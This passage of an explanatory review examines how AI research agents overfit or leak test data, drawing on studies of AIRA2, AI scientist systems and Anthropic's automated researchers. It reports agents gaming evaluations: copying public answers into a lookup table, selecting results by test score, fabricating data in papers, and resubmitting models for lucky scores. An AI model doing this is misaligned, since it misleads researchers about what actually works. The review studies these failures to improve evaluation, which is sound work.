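Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that earlier agents suffered from noisy evaluation rather than from overfitting the validation data. The AIRA2 candidates with the best search scores kept improving on the test data, whereas they should eventually have become worse if AIRA2 had been overfitting its search data. Choosing the final entry on the untouched 10 percent made only a marginal difference. After 24 hours, AIRA2 was about 4 percentile points below where it would have been if it had chosen its entry by test score.

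The early results support this view. At three hours, self-scoring had already lowered the agents' scores by 16.5 points, so most of the loss cannot come from overfitting a validation set by reusing it for several days. But the researchers removed the whole evaluation procedure at once, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each part contributed.

Noise and overfitting are also less distinct than they sound. A lucky split does harm only because the agent prefers the version that got it, just as the best of 400 coin-flip classifiers wins by luck. The experiment makes it unlikely that AIRA2 learned many quirks of one fixed set of examples, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues caution that this could still become a problem when agents have more computing power.

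### Validation-test gaps on 18 research tasks

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the validation-test gap directly for six agents. It gave each agent 18 tasks, such as making a classifier fairer or protecting the privacy of its training data, and ran each task three times for 100 experiments. All six agents used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor. The agents saw only validation scores, and the benchmark tested the version with the best validation score once, at the end.

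For each run, Zou and colleagues calculated the improvement over the starting code on the validation data and on the test data, and divided both by the metric's range. The gap is the absolute difference between the two results. For a task scored by accuracy, a gap of 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Agent | How it searches | Average test improvement | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree | 0.193 | 0.025 |
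| Autoresearch | Keeps only changes that raise the score | 0.192 | 0.033 |
| AIDE | Tree | 0.178 | 0.027 |
| OpenEvolve | Population | 0.151 | 0.045 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate chains of attempts | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| AIRA | Tree | 0.132 | 0.040 |

The gaps are between 13 and 30 percent of the improvements, but overfitting didn't necessarily cause them. An absolute difference doesn't show which score was higher, and chance alone keeps it above zero. If a model nobody selected is truly 81 percent accurate, its scores on 1,000 validation items and 1,000 test items will differ by 1.4 points on average, or 0.014 on this scale.

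The gaps may also miss some overfitting, because Zou and colleagues count any result worse than the starting code as zero improvement. If an agent gained 0.03 on the validation data but lost 0.02 on the test data, the recorded gap would be 0.03 instead of 0.05.

Autoresearch follows the student's rule, and on average it reached its best validation score at experiment 91 of 100. It was still accepting small gains near the end, when they are most likely to be luck. But its gap was in the middle of the range, so greedy search did not lead to unusually large gaps, at least in this comparison.

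### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues tested whether agents overfit by checking how briefly the agents' findings could be described. Under the description-length argument, a model that follows from a short description can't have overfit the validation data much.

The researchers used three agents, all based on Claude Opus. The explorer searched for a good model for up to several hundred rounds and saw only validation scores. Each time it set a new record, a compressor read its logs and code and summarised its strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A reproducer then received this summary and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. The researchers told it to implement the strategy without tuning it.

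A fresh agent has no memory of the search, so the summary was the only thing it received from the explorer.

The reproducer passed if the explorer's validation result was no more than 5 percent better than its own, in relative terms. It passed at 38 of 41 records.

| Dataset | Task | Validation items | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | Predict from census data whether someone earns over $50,000 | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
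| Gene expression | Classify synthetic cases with 20,000 measurements each | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| SST-2 | Tell positive from negative sentences | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify small pictures | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| ImageNet | Classify photographs | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Remove noise from pictures | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| HH-RLHF | Predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
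| WikiText-103 | Predict text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

The three failures came from summaries that left out too much detail. Summaries of 64 tokens had the same pass rate.

On WikiText-103, the researchers shortened one summary further to find out how much it needed to contain. The explorer had changed about 30 settings, but a 16-token summary was enough to reproduce its result. The 8-token version omitted the batch size and some details of the network, and the reproducers did much worse.

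Without a summary, reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries conveyed useful information. But a 5 percent tolerance is too loose to show this on every dataset. On SST-2, reproducers without a summary were 91.1 percent accurate, and the best model in a parallel experiment reached 94.3 percent. The relative difference is only 3.5 percent, so a reproducer without a summary would probably have passed at every record. The same is true for the census data. The synthetic gene data gave a stronger test, because accuracy was 62 percent without a summary and rose to about 75 percent during the search.

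The explorers' scores on separate holdout data are more direct evidence. These scores stayed close to the validation scores on all eight datasets, even though the explorers had never seen the holdout results.

### One bit per submission

Bertran and colleagues also repeated the searches, this time telling the explorer only whether each model beat its previous best. The original Ladder gives more feedback, since it displays a rounded score. On all eight datasets, explorers with only yes-or-no feedback did as well on the holdout data as explorers with full scores, or slightly better.

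This suggests that the agents made little use of the exact scores. It also gives a guarantee for the explorer's own models, because we can count the possible sequences of answers. The researchers allowed at most 50 submissions and seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so by the seventh there are at most

C(49, 6) = 13,983,816

possible sequences, one for each way of placing the other six improvements among the remaining 49 submissions. By the union bound, and with the 5 percent risk of error divided equally among the seven possible improvements, the margin for 5,000 validation items is

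ε = √(ln(2 × 13,983,816 × 7/0.05)/(2 × 5,000)) = 0.047,

or 4.7 points. The first model has a margin of 2.4 points, and the later ones have wider margins because the explorer has used more feedback to build them.

A tighter formula for high accuracies reduces the final margin on CIFAR-10 to 2.5 points. Across the five classification datasets, the differences between validation and holdout accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points, within the calculated margins. The intervals were narrow enough to show that some later models were better than earlier ones.

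### The formal bound for short summaries

The guarantee for a short summary is much weaker. A summary of at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens has no more than V^(B+1) possible versions, so the margin is

ε = √(((B + 1)·ln V + ln(2/d))/(2n)).

With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 (a typical size) and 5,000 validation items, the numerator is 33 × 11.5 + 3.7 = 384. At 95 percent confidence, the margin is √(384/10,000) = 0.196, or 19.6 points. Even with 50,000 validation items, the margin is 6.2 points.

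The bound is this loose because it treats every string of 32 tokens as equally likely, including nonsense, while the real summaries are dense shorthand made up of familiar machine learning terms. Giving likely summaries more weight could tighten the bound. For example, if a language model chosen beforehand gave the actual summary a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, the margin would be about 8.5 points for 5,000 items. Bertran and colleagues leave open how to build a suitable model.

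Even a tight bound would apply only to the reproducer's model. If the explorer's model performs about as well, that suggests the explorer's strategy was simple too, but doesn't prove it.

All these guarantees fail if the language model has memorised the validation data, just as the description-length bound fails if the referee knows the test labels. A fresh agent could then reproduce an inflated score even if its summary contained no labels, and an explorer with one-bit feedback would have information about the labels before its first submission.

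Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results. The explorers needed many rounds to find their best models, and very short summaries did not work. The researchers also made the agents train their ImageNet models from scratch, so that a downloaded network could not introduce information about the validation photographs.

These are good arguments against complete recall, but they don't rule out partial memory. The small difference between validation and holdout scores doesn't either, because the researchers made both sets for most of the datasets by splitting the same public evaluation data, so memorised answers could have raised both scores equally. The synthetic gene data is the best evidence against memorisation, since a language model is unlikely to have seen it before. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with datasets collected after the model's training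 ended.

### When agents can get the answers

Bertran and colleagues tried to cause overfitting to check that their method could detect it. They gave the explorers the validation examples and labels and told them their only goal was to maximise the validation score. They also used a smaller validation set for five of the eight datasets, cutting the one for CIFAR-10 from 5,000 pictures to 200. For two of those five, they changed some of the labels at random.

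The agents trained on the validation data, alone or together with the training data. For 38 of the 102 records, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the holdout result. Reproducers with 128-token summaries could not reproduce any of these 38, because the advantage depended on data they did not have. They also failed on 6 of the other 64.

The method therefore caught every case of severe overfitting and wrongly flagged about 9 percent of the remaining records. If overfitting were rare, most of its flags would be false alarms. Among 100 records with five true cases, it would be expected to flag those five and about nine others.

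The stress test also differs greatly from grad student descent. The agents trained on the answers, which usually inflates scores far more than choosing between models by their scores does. The researchers did not try to model every subtle form of overuse, so the perfect detection rate is little evidence of how well the method would catch a one-point inflation from hundreds of small choices.

Agents can also find answers that researchers have tried to hide. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks taken from recent research. AIRA2 beat the best published result in the benchmark's records on 11 tasks, but the researchers found problems in five when they read the code. On a set of finance questions, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, built a table of questions and answers, and scored 100 percent, compared with the previous record of 78 percent.

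No one told these agents to cheat. AIRA2's hidden evaluation could keep labels out of the agent's workspace but could not stop the agent from finding public copies. The problem here is contamination, which a larger validation set would not have prevented.

### Choosing which result to report

Unlike the agents described so far, AI scientist systems also write a paper about their results. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. Each is a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code built around a language model to make it an agent. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

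Both systems run several experiments and then choose which one to develop or report. To check whether test scores affected that choice, Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects and picked five candidates from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score, and left everything else unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would still make the same choices.

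Each system made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones. The table shows how often it chose each candidate, in percent.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
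| 4 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |

Both systems used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. It never chose the weakest candidate under the original scores, but it chose that candidate about half the time when the scores were changed so that it had the best one.

The experiment shows that the systems select on test data, but not how much this inflates the published scores. With 10,000 test items, as in this task, the inflation could be small. If five models each had a true accuracy of 80 percent, the highest test score among them would on average be about half a percentage point too high. Comparing hundreds of models on a few hundred items would inflate the top score much more.

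The fault is also easy to fix, because developers decide what information the selection step receives. In FML-bench, Zou and colleagues ran The AI Scientist v2 with the test data hidden from all its components, and it had the smallest gap between validation and test results of the six agents.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on test data. They had flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels, so a model that had not trained on them could score no more than about 80 or 70 percent. Five of the 20 papers by The AI Scientist v2 still reported higher scores, including three that reported 100 percent. In those runs, the system had used only part of the data or made up its own, and the papers did not always mention this.

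A reader usually can't discover such choices from the paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to look for four kinds of fault in finished projects, half of which contained the fault it was looking for. The model was right 51 percent of the time when it had only the paper, no better than guessing, and 74 percent when it also had the logs and code.

With the logs and code, the language model caught 67 percent of the projects that selected results by test score, up from 32 percent, while false alarms rose only from 25 to 27 percent. The logs are useful here because they contain the discarded attempts, which the paper leaves out. But the researchers never tested the logs without the code, so the improvement can't be credited to the logs alone.

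### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure success. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy was about 94 percent, a reproducer could be more than four points worse than the explorer and still pass Bertran and colleagues' test. On a crowded Kaggle leaderboard, a much smaller difference can decide a medal. So the same small error in choosing a model could keep an agent from winning a medal on MLE-bench but go unnoticed in the reproduction test.

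The amount of data matters too. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation items in their ordinary experiments, enough to measure an accuracy of 94 percent with a standard error of 0.3 points. AIRA2 searches on a tenth of a competition's labelled data. In a competition with 3,000 labelled examples, that would be 300, and the standard error for an accuracy of 80 percent would be 2.3 points.

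The largest losses occurred when agents controlled their own evaluation or could access the answers. Neither AIRA2 nor Bertran and colleagues' explorers showed much overfitting when a separate program computed the scores on fixed data and hid the labels.

The effect of instructions is harder to judge. In the ordinary experiments, Bertran and colleagues told the explorers to try a range of approaches and choose among them by the metric. In the stress test, they gave the explorers both more aggressive instructions and access to the labels, so the results don't show how much each contributed. AIRA2 copied public answers without such encouragement, which suggests that access matters more than instructions.

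When labels are hidden, the theory allows the most adaptive overfitting for an agent that makes thousands of submissions against a small, fixed validation set. None of these studies tested such an agent. The stress test included small validation sets, but its agents could read the labels, so they didn't need to learn from scores.

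## How do people's choices leak into AI-assisted research?

Suppose the student gives an AI research agent her cat and dog photographs but keeps the test photographs off its computer. The agent trains models and reads their validation scores. Every evening she scores its latest model on the test photographs, and every morning she edits its instructions. On Tuesday the agent starts distorting its training photographs more heavily and the test score drops, so on Wednesday she tells it to leave distortion alone. The agent is now following an instruction based on a test score, even though it has never seen one.

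The agent's log would show no sign of the leak, because it contains only validation scores. Information about the test results reaches the agent through the student, and a single instruction from her can shape hundreds of later experiments. She can also leak information when she rewrites the scaffold, suggests a research direction, supplies published papers, restarts a disappointing run or decides which run to report. These choices do no harm if test results played no part in them.

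### Prompts chosen with labelled examples

Prompts caused this problem before agents did. In few-shot learning, a language model gets a few worked examples in its prompt and then has to solve new cases. Its accuracy depends heavily on the wording around the examples, so researchers tried several wordings and kept the best.

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) asked how much of the reported ability came from the choice of prompt. They tested nine models on 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace. Each kind had five worked examples and up to 16 prompts, with an average of 12. In one condition, they chose the prompt by its accuracy on many held-out examples, as earlier researchers had done. In the other, they chose it using only the five worked examples, for instance by hiding one at a time and checking how well the model predicted it from the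 other four.

Prompts chosen using the five examples were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than those chosen using held-out data. They closed only 20 to 40 percent of the accuracy gap between an average prompt and the best one. For GPT-3, the largest model, choosing with the five examples found the best prompt 21 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for choosing at random.

Some of the 5-to-7-point gap may be luck. Perez and colleagues estimated each prompt's accuracy on about 120 examples, which gives a standard error of up to 4.6 points. If they picked and scored the best prompt on the same examples, as their description suggests, its score is too high for the same reason that the best of 400 coin-flip classifiers' score is. The rest of the gap is a real difference between prompts.

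Choosing a prompt on a large validation set is legitimate, but the mistake was to claim that the model had learned the task from five examples when a person had used many more to choose its prompt. Perez and colleagues argue that researchers should compare such a system with models trained on all the labelled examples, including those used to choose the prompt.

### Scaffolds built around a benchmark

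A scaffold can carry much more information than a prompt, because its programmer can write knowledge of particular test questions into the code. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) considers this worse than contamination, because a language model may not remember a test question from its training data, but a program that contains the answer will always use it. In principle, a lookup table of answers could score 100 percent on many agent benchmarks.

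The paper's main example is WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. The leading agent at the time, STeP, completed 35.8 percent of them, over ten points more than its nearest rival. Chance can't explain a lead that large on 812 tasks. But STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. For example, the agent opened a Reddit user's profile by adding a set ending to the web address, a method that would fail if the site changed its addresses. This design made sense for the developers, who had set out to solve tasks known in advance. But the leaderboard score misleads a company looking for an agent to use on other websites.

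A holdout of unfamiliar tasks would expose such shortcuts. *AI Agents That Matter* argues that the more general an agent is claimed to be, the more the holdout should differ from the public tasks. For an agent that is supposed to handle any website, the holdout should contain new kinds of task, not just more examples of the old ones. Only five of the 17 benchmarks the paper examined had a suitable holdout or plans for one. Seven had no holdout and no announced plan to add one.

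Agent benchmarks are also small. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) describes the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had 101 agents built on 23 scaffolds but only 89 tasks. Each agent attempts every task five times, which averages out some of the agent's randomness but doesn't add tasks. With 89 tasks, the 95 percent margin is 14.4 points for one agent fixed in advance and 21.6 points if it has to hold for all 101 agents at once.

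One remedy is to choose the scaffold on one benchmark and test it on others. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) does this with four versions of the agent AIDE. The researchers ran all four under the same limits on benchmarks not used for selection, including a set of Kaggle competitions and a weather-forecasting task. A scaffold that led only because it fit the quirks of the first benchmark would be unlikely to keep its lead on the others.

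### Choosing among 512 alternatives

Suppose a researcher has 8 scaffolds and 16 prompts, and runs every combination 4 times. The runs differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. That gives

8 × 16 × 4 = 512

finished systems to choose from. She scores them on 500 test items and reports the best. By the union bound, the 95 percent margins are

one system: √(ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 500)) = 0.061

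512 systems: √(ln(2 × 512/0.05)/(2 × 500)) = 0.100,

or about 6 points and 10 points. The wider margin depends on four assumptions:

- She lists all the scaffolds and prompts and the number of restarts before she scores anything.
- The 500 items are independent random draws from the kind of task she wants to make a claim about.
- Each item contributes a score between 0 and 1.
- Nothing inside a run depends on the 500 items. The agent can't read their scores or answers, and the people who wrote the scaffolds and prompts hadn't seen them either.

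She doesn't need to score all 512 systems. She could compare the 8 scaffolds using the first prompt, try the other 15 prompts on the winner, and then run the best combination three more times. That takes 26 scores, and each step depends on the one before. The 10-point margin still holds, because every system she could have reached is on her list. A reader who counted only the 26 published scores would calculate a margin of 8.3 points, which is too narrow, because she used earlier scores to choose which systems to try next.

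The margin is an upper limit, and the best score is probably inflated by less. If all 512 systems had a true accuracy of 80 percent and made their mistakes independently, the best score would be 5.4 points too high on average. That average would fall to about 3 points if every pair of systems were both right or both wrong on 90 percent of the items.

The guarantee no longer holds when she reads the failed items and writes a new prompt, because that prompt isn't on the list and she could have written a vast number of others. Arora and Zhang counted English at one bit per character, and at that rate a new prompt of 300 characters needs 300 bits. The margin on 500 items is then 46 points, which guarantees almost nothing. The new prompt may well be a real improvement, but she can no longer use these 500 items to show it.

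Money limits such searches more than statistics does. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* puts the median cost of running one agent through a set of established benchmarks at about $800. At that price, testing all 512 systems would cost about $410,000. Researchers therefore tend to try a few alternatives and revise them by hand. This costs less, but the revised systems won't be on any list written in advance.

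### Logged scores and published results

An agent can see test scores even if its instructions forbid using them. In *ASIA*, Piga and Forgione (2026) report this problem in their own system, which uses a coding agent based on Claude to build models of physical systems from measurements. The agent chose between models by cross-validation on the training data, but the program also logged each model's test performance so that the researchers could follow progress. They told the agent not to use these numbers but concede that the numbers may still have influenced its reasoning.

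They did not measure the influence, but someone could by reversing the logged test scores, as Luo and colleagues did with AI scientist systems. Writing the scores to a file the agent can't open would prevent this leak, but if the student could read that file, her morning edits would still leak information.

Piga and Forgione also describe a leak that hiding the scores wouldn't stop. They gave the agent summaries of earlier work and suggested which kinds of model to try. Published methods are usually well regarded because of their test scores, often on the same test data, so an agent that starts from the literature already has some information about the test set.

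Their second experiment shows how this can happen. The task was to predict the flight of a small drone, and the best earlier method combined the equations of flight with a neural network. The agent's instructions suggested trying physics-based and hybrid models. By its third iteration, the agent had built the physics of motion into its network and already matched the best result from 30 attempts by a random search. Its final model beat the earlier method on most measures when tested on the same flight.

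The hint was good advice, and a human engineer would have read the same paper. Combining physics with a network should also help on other flights. But the earlier researchers' results on that test flight may have helped make the hint look good, so the flight is no longer fully independent evidence for it, as a new flight would be.

### Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researchers

The most detailed record of these choices comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave teams of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic announced the results on 14 April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

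The problem is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In the main experiment, a small model predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and the agents had to use its flawed predictions as labels to train a model about eight times as large.

The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

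PGR = (student − weak teacher)/(ceiling − weak teacher),

where "student" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on the weak labels and "ceiling" is its accuracy when trained on correct ones. Suppose the weak teacher is 60 percent accurate and the ceiling is 80 percent. A student with 75 percent accuracy then has a score of (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The agents therefore had far more attempts, which should give them some advantage, just as testing 27 private versions gives a company an advantage on Chatbot Arena.

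People also helped the agents search by giving each of the nine a different research direction to start from. This team improved faster and finished higher than nine agents without assigned directions, which soon converged on a few approaches such as self-training. A direction leaks test information only if test results influenced the choice. That is hard to rule out here, because the people who gave the directions had spent a week tuning methods on the same problem. But the directions were vague, so they can't have conveyed much about individual test items.

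The scoring procedure leaked far more. The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned their test set into a validation set. Part of the test set came from different sources than the training data, which is usually a harder test, but this doesn't protect against selection when the agents also receive scores on that part.

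In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation. If the next model copies its teacher's answers on the test items, it inherits some of the teacher's lucky guesses, and choosing the best seed again adds more. The agents found other ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. Capping submissions suppressed such behaviour only when the cap was very strict, about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

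Simple selection probably doesn't explain the whole lead. With the accuracies in the example above, raising PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 means gaining almost 15 percentage points of accuracy. If the test set had 2,000 items, the best of 1,000 equally good models would on average score only 3 points above its true accuracy, which is 0.15 on the PGR scale. But the agents' search was adaptive, so their score could be inflated by more than that. We would need new data to find out how much of the improvement is real.

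Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' ideas on new mathematics and programming datasets, allowing changes to hyperparameters but not to the methods. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's guesses before any training, and those were much worse on programming.

Wen and colleagues also tried one idea, which had scored 0.78 in the original search, in Anthropic's production system, using Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect that they failed to get useful enough guesses from the larger model, and they tried only one way of asking for them. So the production test doesn't show that the original gain was overfitting. A method can also fail to transfer because it suits one pair of models, even if its score on them was accurate.

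### How the follow-up held data back

Four months later, a follow-up by an overlapping team separated search data from test data more carefully. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked Claude agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models, such as deception or flattering agreement with the user. For each kind, they used data in three ways:

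- The agents tried to improve the score on three to five public benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names but saw none of the test examples.
- The researchers kept another benchmark secret, and the computer's operating system blocked the agents from reading it.
- Petri, a program that holds conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour, served as the final test.

For all ten behaviours, the method with the best search score beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The researchers then used the secret benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen one with Petri and on larger models. They say that this choice made the secret benchmark a validation set, and that the test was Petri, which they did not use for selection. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on Petri in almost every comparison.

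Chen and colleagues also claim that an agent can't overfit a benchmark whose examples it never sees. This is too strong, since the majority vote of coin flips overfit using only scores. They do admit that the agents' best search score is biased upward because it is the highest of about 150. If the 150 methods were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high.

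The researchers took two steps to limit the effects of hindsight and luck. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training, and the system froze the text before any result came in. This prevents HARKing, though not selection among the frozen papers. The researchers also searched the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating and excluded 39. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score, and one such resubmission reached the top three. Excluding exact repeats is only a partial remedy, because an agent can make a trivial change and get another chance at a lucky score.

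This time, agents reached similar scores whether they started from an experienced safety researcher's idea (30 runs) or chose their own (30 runs). Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

The most likely reason for the contrast with April is that all the agents in the follow-up first read a survey of earlier research, so even those without a human idea had plenty to start from. In a test on flattering agreement, removing the survey lowered the score from 29.4 to 20.7 percent of the possible improvement. The test had only one run per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It also doesn't show whether the survey helped by providing general knowledge or by describing methods that had already won on the same public benchmarks.

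The comparison between the agents and human researchers was again uneven. The 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to propose an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents could revise theirs about 150 times. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The agent tried more than 50 solutions, using Petri to guide its search. The best reached 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Because the agent searched using Petri, which was the test in the main experiment, the 65 percent partly reflects selection and needs a separate check.

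### Leaked answers and the enzyme dispute

A leaked answer shows an agent what to produce, whereas a score only shows how well an attempt did. The agent needs to see the answer only once, so counting its attempts can't reveal the leak. A dispute in September 2026 was about leaked answers, although people often suspect both kinds of leak when an AI discovery is reported.

On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked Claude to search a large database for interesting new examples of such enzymes. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and selected 3,500 candidates,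 then narrowed them to 20. Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years without publishing their results. As The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), they had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic named the repeating pattern and its link to the enzyme as Claude's main contribution, but Mestre said his group had found this more than a year earlier.

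Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists couldn't read them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

Both accounts of the facts could be true. Two groups that search the same kinds of gene data can find the same pattern independently, and Mestre finding it first wouldn't show that Claude had learned of it from him. If his suspicion were correct, the fault would be contamination, not adaptive reuse. Outsiders would need to check Anthropic's training data to settle the question.

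The scientists' own influence is also hard to assess. The Irish Times notes that they did not describe their exact prompts. "High-level direction" could mean one general request or a series of requests revised after each disappointing search. Without the prompts and the number of earlier searches, readers can't tell how much of the discovery was Claude's.

### Research questions without published answers

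Unpublished research can also provide a cleaner test, if its authors agree to keep the results from the agent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses such a test, which it calls a shadow evaluation. Agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

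They designed it partly because people making earlier claims could choose which run to report. A developer can send many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the ones that get in. If each paper had a 10 percent chance of getting in, a developer who submitted 20 would have at least one accepted 88 percent of the time.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and separate credit for computing. The authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and the researchers gave no guidance specific to either question. Both papers clearly failed, with grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the programming and ran the experiments, but they gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. Another attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways.

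Kirgis and colleagues documented three interventions in the main runs. They repaired a software fault, extended the deadline by 24 hours after the agents submitted drafts that their own reviews rated a weak reject, and asked for a more readable rewrite. The repair was necessary regardless of the drafts, but the extension and the rewrite were responses to them, and choices like these can inflate a result.

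The researchers had also run pilots on the same two questions, studied what went wrong, and changed the scaffold, for example by telling the agents to explore for longer. They allowed only changes that would suit machine learning research in general, but they chose them after seeing failures on these two questions. If the agents had succeeded, a sceptic could have asked whether the scaffold had been fitted to the test. Because the agents failed despite this help, the leak makes the negative result more convincing.

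Other biases could have worked against the agents. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the researchers disclosed that they had been publicly sceptical of rapid AI self-improvement. Two questions are also far too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. The design prevents agents from taking hints from published answers, but each question works only until its paper appears, so a larger study needs a steady supply of unpublished work.

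### A protocol for steering agents

These cases suggest a procedure for a researcher who wants to steer an agent and still report a trustworthy result:

1. **Write down the starting point.** Before the first run, she records the question, the scoring rule, the scaffolds and prompts she plans to compare, and the number of restarts. She also lists the papers and suggestions she will give the agent, and any test results that she or their authors have already seen.
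2. **Separate the scores.** A separate program scores the search on validation data. Neither she nor the agent can read test scores until the end, and the program doesn't write them to a log.
3. **Log every intervention.** She notes what she changed, when, and what she had just seen. Readers can then tell a repaired fault from a prompt she rewrote because the score was low.
4. **Count every run.** The count includes pilots, crashes and abandoned runs, and she publishes all the scores. She decides beforehand how to treat unfinished runs. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, for instance, a run that hits a secondary limit, such as the time limit, receives the score of its best candidate so far.
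5. **Freeze one system.** She chooses it by validation score and fixes its model version, prompts, tools and code. If she wants to compare it with a human-tuned method, she freezes that too, and reports how many attempts each side had.
6. **Test once on new data.** Ideally, she collects the data after the freeze, from a source that neither the agent nor the language model has seen. With 500 new items, the margin for the frozen system is 6 points, however many alternatives she tried before. For a margin of 3 points she needs about 2,050 items.
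7. **Report the result, whatever it is.** If she changes the system because of the result, those items become validation data, and the next version needs new ones.
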